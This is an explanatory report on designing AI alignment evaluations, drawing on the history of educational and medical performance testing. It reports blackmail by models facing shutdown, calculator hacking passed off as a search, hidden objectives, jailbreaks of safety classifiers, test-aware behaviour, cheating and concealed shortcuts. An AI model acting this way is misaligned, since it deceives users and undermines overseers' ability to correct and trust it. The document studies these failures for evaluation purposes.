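| 105 pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| 120 pupils, California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Differences between raters were negligible in all five, so one well-trained rater may be enough. But Shavelson and colleagues estimated that the California test would need ten 15-minute tasks, or two and a half hours, to score a pupil reliably. Pupils' results varied a great deal even across the six sealed boxes, which were about as similar as tasks can be. This weakens the reply from some reformers that the tasks weren't similar enough. Making tasks more alike would also make them less representative of the subject.

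Some of this variation may come from the day and not the task. A later paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, takes up an objection by Cronbach and others that pupils usually do each task only once, so a low score on the paper towel task could reflect trouble with that task or just a bad day. In a small test in the 1993 report, 26 pupils did two of the experiments in May and again in October. Only 4% of the variance came from lasting differences between pupils, while 32% depended on the task and 59% on the particular combination of task and occasion. The pupils were a uniform, high-scoring group, so the 4% would be higher in an ordinary class.

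AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can run the same model on the same scenario a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts. This lets them separate the effect of the scenario from random variation between runs.

The way of observing a task also affected the results. Shavelson and colleagues had 186 pupils do two tasks under four methods: expert observation, notebooks marked afterwards, a computer simulation, and short-answer questions. Notebook scores correlated with the expert's at 0.84 for the sealed boxes and 0.71 for an experiment on sow bugs. The average correlation between two randomly chosen methods was only 0.42. Pupils averaged 3.90 out of 6 on the simulation, compared with 3.35 on the real equipment. A good record of the work was a reasonable substitute for watching it, and a simulation was a poorer one. The same may not hold for AI agents, but these results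 are a reason to check a simulated office against real work before trusting it.

### Vermont lets pupils choose

Vermont went further than the science tests and let teachers and pupils choose the tasks. In 1991–92, fourth and eighth graders across the state kept folders of their mathematics and writing, and teachers marked the contents on four-point scales. The state wanted good data about its schools without the narrowed teaching it had seen elsewhere.

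Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, found that two raters' marks for the same work correlated at only 0.33 to 0.43 on average. On the state's ordinary writing test, where every pupil answered the same prompts, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.67. A high rate of agreement could be misleading. Raters gave 89% of eighth-graders the same mark on one mathematics criterion, but the correlation was 0.35 because nearly everyone got the lowest mark. Education Week (1992) reported that Vermont would publish only statewide portfolio results.

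Raters agreed more the next year, especially in mathematics. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports that the correlation between raters' total mathematics scores rose from 0.60 to 0.72 in fourth grade and from 0.53 to 0.79 in eighth. The state had brought the mathematics raters together at one site and trained them more uniformly, which may explain the gain. In writing, the correlations rose only from 0.49 to 0.56 in fourth grade and from 0.60 to 0.63 in eighth. Raters who marked the same folder twice, two days apart, agreed with themselves more than with each other, so part of the disagreement arose because individual raters consistently applied different standards.

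In Vermont, adding tasks improved reliability no more than adding raters did. A fourth-grader's score on a typical mathematics criterion had a reliability of 0.45 with seven pieces of work and one rater. Doubling the number of pieces would have raised it to 0.54, and adding a second rater would have raised it to 0.56. Raters disagreed much more than in the science experiments, and their opinion of one piece seemed to affect their marks for the others. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much error comes from each source before deciding whether to add tasks or raters. To get even a total mathematics score to a reliability of 0.85, each folder would have needed more than 25 pieces and at least two raters per piece, which amounts to over three hours of marking.

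The portfolios did seem to change teaching. Nearly three-quarters of the principals interviewed in 1993 reported improvements, and about 45% mentioned more emphasis on higher-order thinking, usually problem-solving. The year before, 86% had called the programme a burden. These are principals' impressions, not measurements of what pupils learned. RAND's summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), concludes that the programme had so far largely failed to produce good data but had promising effects on instruction. Frederiksen would have expected roughly this result from a slow test that pupils learn from.

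Reviews of real work with AI are likely to have Vermont's problem, because no two projects give a model the same opportunities for flattery.

### Ten short patients instead of one long one

*Assessment of Clinical Competence Using Objective Structured Examination* (Harden and colleagues, 1975) described a compromise used in medicine, an exam in which students moved round a series of stations in a hospital ward. At one station a student might take a patient's history, and at the next answer questions about the findings. All the students faced the same tasks, and the examiners decided in advance how to mark them. Many later versions use actors who present the same illness to every candidate. In the invented exam above, replacing one long case with ten stations would raise the coefficient from 0.30 to 0.77.

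Examiners often mark stations with checklists, which make marks more consistent but can miss expertise. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, Hodges and colleagues (1999) tested 42 people at eight stations. (OSCE is the usual abbreviation for these exams.) Experienced doctors scored lower than residents and students on the checklists but higher on examiners' overall ratings. A plausible reason is that experts ask only the questions that matter and skip the rest of the list. Checklist scoring can therefore be narrow even when people do it, which suggests that judges add most when they are free to weigh what they see. Overall ratings have their own weakness, since an examiner may favor someone who seems confident.

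Exam stations with actors are expensive to run. Candidates for a US medical licence paid about $1,300 to examine 12 actors until the organisers ended that part of the exam in 2021. Short stations also miss behaviour that develops over time. Fifteen minutes with an actor can't show whether a doctor follows up a worrying blood test three weeks later. Similarly, a ten-turn conversation can't show whether a model gradually drops an objection.

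### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace is the closest equivalent to a station in AI evaluation. Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found blackmail rates of up to 96%, had a model handle email for a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model, and a model grader decided which emails were blackmail. Once someone has written such a scenario, another run costs little more than the computing.

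For the same reason, evaluators may be tempted to run one scenario many times instead of writing more. A hundred runs give a precise rate for that scenario, but they still cover only one task, so the examinee-by-task error doesn't shrink. That error could be large, since Blandfort and Pawar found that behaviour in one scenario was usually a poor guide to behaviour in a similar one.

Evaluators can get many more tasks by rebuilding them from real work. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment with 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. Before deploying agents built on GPT-5.5 internally, OpenAI had the new model take over in sessions that GPT-5.4 had originally handled. Letting it act on live systems could have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' outputs.

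At first the imitation was poor. A model comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool replies. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tracked. As a check, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.4 and got rates close to those in its real sessions.

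### Experts who try to break the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how Anthropic red-teamed a system for blocking dangerous requests, which means it had people deliberately try to make the system fail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. To count, the answers had to be about as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Nobody succeeded, but this version of the system refused too many harmless requests.

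Anthropic then opened a revised version, which refused fewer requests, to the public. Within a week, four of 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first result therefore applied to one version tested with one amount of effort. Red-teamers can prove that a failure is possible, and often it is one that nobody had thought to list. Their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it, and if they find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

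Researchers can measure how well experts find problems in a model by planting one. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward, and to hide that objective. They told four teams to look for something wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. Four teams and one model are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that access may matter as much as expertise. Known cases help calibrate any expert, which is why METR mixed human-written code into the work that its maintainers reviewed.

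### Replaying real conversations

Red-teamers look for the worst conversations a model could have. To estimate how a new model behaves in ordinary ones, OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, deletes the older model's last reply and has the new model write another. Model graders then check the new replies for misbehaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real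 rates.

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 replies might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The replays predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in seven.

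An even cheaper forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, did about as well overall as the replays. The replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. But among the categories where the rate of misbehavior changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs warning about, the replays were more accurate in eight of 11.

Replays can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. In a behavior called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used a web browser to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a search. An answer key for honesty would probably not have included this behavior, but Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of the replayed conversations would have exposed it before release.

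OpenAI gives no price for the method, but it describes a one-time cost for building the software, after which wider coverage takes more computing but not more staff. Even with more computing, the method can still miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, and OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it would miss a model that softens its doubts over a month, although the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating more turns. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where some of the most consequential work happens.

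Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65. An independent evaluator could learn something useful from such forecasts, but not enough to tell whether a small change was real.

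### Watching what happens after release

Observing a model in use is the surest way to learn how it behaves there. OpenAI ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might fix. They discovered the error only because they repeated the measurement after release.

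Real use can also expose failures that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited group of staff used for long, open-ended tasks. It failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and began monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited use.

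Someone still has to spot the failure among millions of conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to examine users' responses, since a complaint or correction often means something has gone wrong. This method takes little effort and can find faults without a list of what to look for. It is weakest for sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain, and for omissions that users never discover.

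The biggest drawback of this evidence is that collecting it can harm users, which an evaluation budget doesn't show. A trial among staff limits the harm, but staff at an AI company may use a model very differently from a worried patient or a teenager.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

Realistic scenarios are of little use if models can tell a test from real work and behave better in the test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on an evaluator's judgment that a scenario is realistic.

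Evaluators can measure how realistic a test is by comparing it with real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations, such as SWE-bench, as tests. Because the model mistakes some real conversations for tests, even a perfect simulation wouldn't score zero.

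A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about being tested while it works, so OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated or overseen. Replays and real conversations again gave similar rates. This check relies on models writing down their suspicions, and a model could learn not to. A high recognition rate also doesn't prove that a test is worthless, since a model may solve a programming problem the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Researchers would have to vary the clues while keeping the task the same to find out whether recognition changes what a model does.

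During its break-ins, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the real systems it was attacking were fake. So even in real use, a model may not behave as it would if it knew its actions had consequences.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

The other main objection is that people can read too much into striking behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers would reject, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The most famous of the remarkable episodes that the ape researchers collected was the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan, which might have been a new compound word or separate comments on the water and the bird. When Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing followed cues from the teachers.

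Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, weak theory, and a tendency to attribute human motives to models. Realistic tests are particularly open to this criticism because they produce long, vivid records, and a reader told that a model might scheme can find a motive in almost any of them.

One verified case of an agent deleting another team's file shows that the agent can do it, and that may be enough for a developer to want to fix it at once. Estimating how often this happens requires a sample, and explaining why requires a comparison. Lynch and colleagues ran such a comparison for blackmail, using a scenario in which the company kept the model's original goal and nobody planned to replace the model. Most models then never resorted to blackmail, and the two exceptions did so in under 5% of runs, so the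 threat of replacement or the conflict of goals made a difference. It remains unclear how much of the behaviour depended on an inbox that put news of a shutdown next to evidence of a secret affair, making blackmail an almost obvious move.

In a replay, researchers can give two models the same conversations and count the same behaviour in each, which provides the missing control. A grader still has to decide whether a reply was deceptive or merely mistaken, and people who don't know which model wrote the reply should check a sample of those decisions.

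## How can an evaluator find and fill the gaps?

Few evaluators can afford to have experts read every output, so they need to know which parts of alignment their cheaper tests leave out. To find out, they can write down the claim that the evaluation should support and list its facets before anyone chooses a scoring method. They can then record how the current tests score each facet, test at least one facet in two formats, have people judge a sample of the cases that need human judgement, and report which facets remain untested.

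The order matters because a team that has already decided to score with a program will tend to think of facets that a program can score.

### Start with the claim

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. For example, a model that finds errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be unable to help a user whose experiment has failed. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out an unstated assumption in developers' plans for testing dangerous capabilities. Evaluators choose proxy tasks and try to get the model to do them. If they can't, they assume that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. Even when they run the tests carefully, that conclusion depends on how well the proxy tasks cover the danger.

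Some developers now organise their evidence around explicit claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely. Only one of its four supporting claims concerns the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to claiming that nothing important is missing. Stating this separately gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

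A developer might want to tell customers that its coding agent reports honestly on its own work. A testable version of that claim might be that, after a programming job of up to a day, the agent's final report gives the person who requested the work a fair idea of what the agent did and how well that worked. This version already excludes longer jobs and reports to anyone else.

### List the facets, then look at the tests

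Bean and colleagues recommend defining what a benchmark measures, acknowledging which aspects it excludes, and measuring any sub-components separately. They also suggest saying what the concept is not when people disagree about its definition. For example, a developer testing for honest reporting might specify that leaving out a trivial detail is not a failure.

Suppose the developer settles on three facets and currently has one test, a program that compares the agent's statements with the log.

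| Facet | Example of a failure | Current scoring | Scoring it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy of the report | The agent says all tests pass when two failed | Outcome check | Outcome check |
| Disclosure of shortcuts | The agent hard-codes an answer and doesn't mention it | None, though the logs exist | Model grader with the log |
| Fair presentation of uncertain results | The agent reports the best of five runs as typical | None, though the logs exist | Expert |

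The two empty rows are cases of thin scoring, because the developer already has the records and only has to rescore them. If no task produced an uncertain result, the third row would be a case of omission, and the developer would have to write new tasks.

The developer should look beyond the team that builds the tests when listing facets. Useful sources include users' complaints, records of past incidents, and a reviewer who reads a few dozen reports without a rubric and notes anything misleading. Reviewers should keep an "other" category even after the list is finished. In the coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, half of the recurring faults fell outside the rubric's categories.

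### Try one facet in two formats

A developer might hope to test disclosure with less effort by using multiple-choice questions. Each question would describe a job in which a programmer hard-coded an answer, and the models would choose which of four summaries to send. To check whether this works, the developer can give the same models the actual jobs and see what they write after hard-coding an answer themselves.

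A gap between the formats matters most if its size varies from model to model, as it did in Gringras's sycophancy comparison, because the developer then can't correct the score from the easily graded format by subtracting a fixed amount. Testing a second facet in both formats would also provide the data for a small version of Campbell and Fiske's trait-and-method matrix.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can handle a required format, since 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed call for structured output that can itself be difficult to produce. They also suggest checking any software that extracts answers from replies, and allowing retries so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of the quality being measured.

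In this comparison, the developer can observe whether an agent discloses a shortcut only when the agent takes one. If an agent takes shortcuts in 10% of jobs, the developer needs to run about 1,000 jobs to get 100 usable cases. The developer could instead give the agent a half-finished job that already contains a shortcut, but disclosing someone else's shortcut is probably easier than disclosing one's own.

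### Dividing $8,000

Suppose the developer has $8,000 for scoring and considers the three facets equally important. An outcome check costs $0.05 a case, a model grader $0.50 and an expert $50. Scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every facet. The developer wants to minimize the standard error of the overall score, which is a weighted average.

If facet i has weight w, standard deviation σ and n cases, it contributes w²σ²/n to the variance of the overall score. One more case reduces that contribution by about w²σ²/n² and costs c. The money does the most good when an extra dollar would reduce the variance equally on every facet, so w²σ²/(n²c) should be the same for all of them. That gives a standard rule from survey sampling:

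n is proportional to wσ/√c

An expert review costs 1,000 times as much as an outcome check, so the developer should pay for about one review for every 32 checks (√1,000 ≈ 32), not one for every 1,000.

| Facet | Cases | Spending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4,470 | $224 | 0.4 points |
| Disclosure of shortcuts | 1,410 | $705 | 0.8 points |
| Fair presentation | 141 | $7,050 | 2.5 points |

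The overall score then has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the developer spent the same amount on each facet, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The rule gives that precision for about $3,400.

Alternatively, the developer could spend the whole $8,000 on 160,000 outcome checks. This would reduce the standard error for factual accuracy from 0.4 points to less than 0.1, but the developer would learn nothing about the other two facets. If accuracy were 95%, the average of all three could be anything from 32% to 98%.

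### What the example assumes

The standard deviation of 0.3 is about right for a pass-or-fail score when 90% of cases pass, but it would be 0.5 if only half passed. If fair presentation had a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule would add only about seven expert reviews, because expert reviews already take nearly nine-tenths of the money. The overall standard error would rise to 1.4 points. The developer can run a small pilot to roughly estimate each standard deviation before committing the full budget.

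The prices cover only scoring. If each case also required a new run of the agent at $5, a price within the range *Agents' Last Exam* reported for its tasks, $8,000 would pay for about 297, 284 and 90 cases, and the standard error would be 1.3 points. Saved records of ordinary work avoid this cost, but they may contain few runs with shortcuts. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, collecting 1,410 cases of cheating would take about 176,000 runs.

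The formula also assumes that each score is right on average. A grader that misses half of the undisclosed shortcuts will do so whether it grades 1,410 cases or 14,100, so the developer still has to measure the grader's errors and, where possible, correct for them. An expert who reads a whole record can grade both the report's accuracy and its disclosure of shortcuts, which provides a rough check on the two cheaper methods. The 141 expert cases should be different jobs, since repeated runs of one job would provide little evidence about other jobs.

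The most important assumption is the equal weights. Here are two imaginary agents:

| | Accuracy | Disclosure | Fair presentation | Equal weights | Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 70% | 77% | 79% |

Changing the weights raises Agent A's score by 11 points, about 12 times the standard error in the example, and puts it ahead of Agent B. More data would not settle which agent reports more honestly, because the answer depends on how much fair presentation matters compared with accuracy. Agent B leads whenever fair presentation gets more than three-quarters as much weight as accuracy.

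The weights have less effect on the division of money. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the rule still calls for about 107 expert reviews. So a developer who considers fair presentation a minor part of honesty can't use this rule to justify leaving it out.

### What current guidance recommends

Much of this procedure follows Bean and colleagues' checklist, which also covers how to choose test items. They recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the possible tasks into groups and samples from each. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling even in part. They give the example of an exam that prohibits calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles large numbers. An evaluator of the coding agent would make the same mistake by using only jobs that finish without problems, since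 these rarely give the agent anything awkward to report. They also note that a small, well-designed set of items can be more valid than a larger one and cost less to run.

NIST's January 2026 draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, follow a similar sequence of defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and then analysing and reporting the results. They apply only to automated benchmarks, so in the example they would cover the facet that takes 3% of the budget and perhaps the one scored by a model grader, but not the expert reviews. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. It also asked for comments, until 31 March 2026, on when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than the alternatives.

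Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations, which cover design, running and reporting, define a safety evaluation as a test of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Severity would matter for the coding agent too, because a false report that all tests pass is worse for a hospital's prescription system than for a hobbyist's game. Anthropic also distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from users who ask an innocent question with dangerous consequences, such as what the right dose of a drug is. Likewise, one customer might ask the agent to hide a shortcut from a client, while another never asks whether it took any. An agent could handle one situation well and the other badly, so the developer should sample both.

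In a separate set of criteria for good evaluations, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. For a score around 90%, those minimums give standard errors of about 3 points and 1 point. Anthropic also recommends averaging repeated attempts and involving subject-matter experts, particularly in borderline cases. The $8,000 plan has enough cases to meet both minimums. But 100 items might all come from a single facet, so an evaluator also has to check coverage.

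### Tests, monitoring and audits together

Even a careful list of facets leaves out failures nobody has imagined. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. It counts its simulations of deployment as part of the monitoring.

OpenAI notes that results from the fixed tests may not hold elsewhere and that models may know they are being evaluated. Monitoring is less artificial, but a monitor can look at too little of the record. When OpenAI's staff tried a long-running model, approving actions one at a time wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore uses a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause the work. On a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI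 deliberately made the first version conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less.

Adversarial audits have the same limits as red-teaming, but they can suggest new facets. For the coding agent, an auditor might set an impossible deadline, praise the agent for good news and see whether its reports become more optimistic. If they do, that would justify adding a facet, such as honesty under pressure, and the evaluator could then use a fixed test to estimate how often the problem occurs.

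Evaluators can also build new tests from failures found in use. OpenAI reports that improving on the tests it built from the long-running model's failures led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures for the improvement, but the result suggests that training against tests built from real failures can improve behaviour as well as scores. Such tests cover only failures that someone noticed, and OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

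### Who chooses the facets and weights?

The developer knows the system best and has the most to gain from a flattering choice of facets. Publishing the facets and weights before running the tests prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the results. The evaluator can also ask the people who will rely on the claim how they would weight the facets. A customer who never reads the agent's code might give disclosure of shortcuts half the weight, while one who checks every line might care more about fair presentation of uncertain results.

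Outside evaluators can also choose what to measure, if they are free to. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), such evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

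OpenAI's arrangements divide the choice. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

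1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This is a good division of the subject because each claim requires different evidence and a failure on one wouldn't be hidden by an average. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An evaluator with restricted access may be unable to test a facet it would otherwise have chosen.

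### Reporting what is missing

Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The coding agent's developer could do much the same in a paragraph that gives the score, scoring method and number of cases for each facet, and the model grader's measured error rates. The developer would also state that nobody tested jobs longer than a day or reports to third parties, and that the experts read 141 records, too few to rule out a rare but serious kind of misreporting. If no expert found a particular fault in 141 randomly chosen records, its true rate could still be about 2%.

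A single summary score is convenient for tracking one product over time if the facets and weights stay the same. Bean and colleagues also accept that combining several measures of the same concept can help when none is adequate alone. But the developer should withhold the overall score if a facet has no score, because leaving that facet out of the average assumes it would match the rest. The developer should also withhold the overall score if the grader's sensitivity is unknown and might differ between the models it compares.

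When different reasonable weights would change which agent ranks higher, as they do for Agents A and B, the developer should also publish the three facet scores instead of a combined score. If customers would refuse to use an agent that hides shortcuts, even one whose reports are otherwise accurate, the developer should set a separate minimum score for disclosure. With a minimum of 90%, both agents would fail regardless of their averages.
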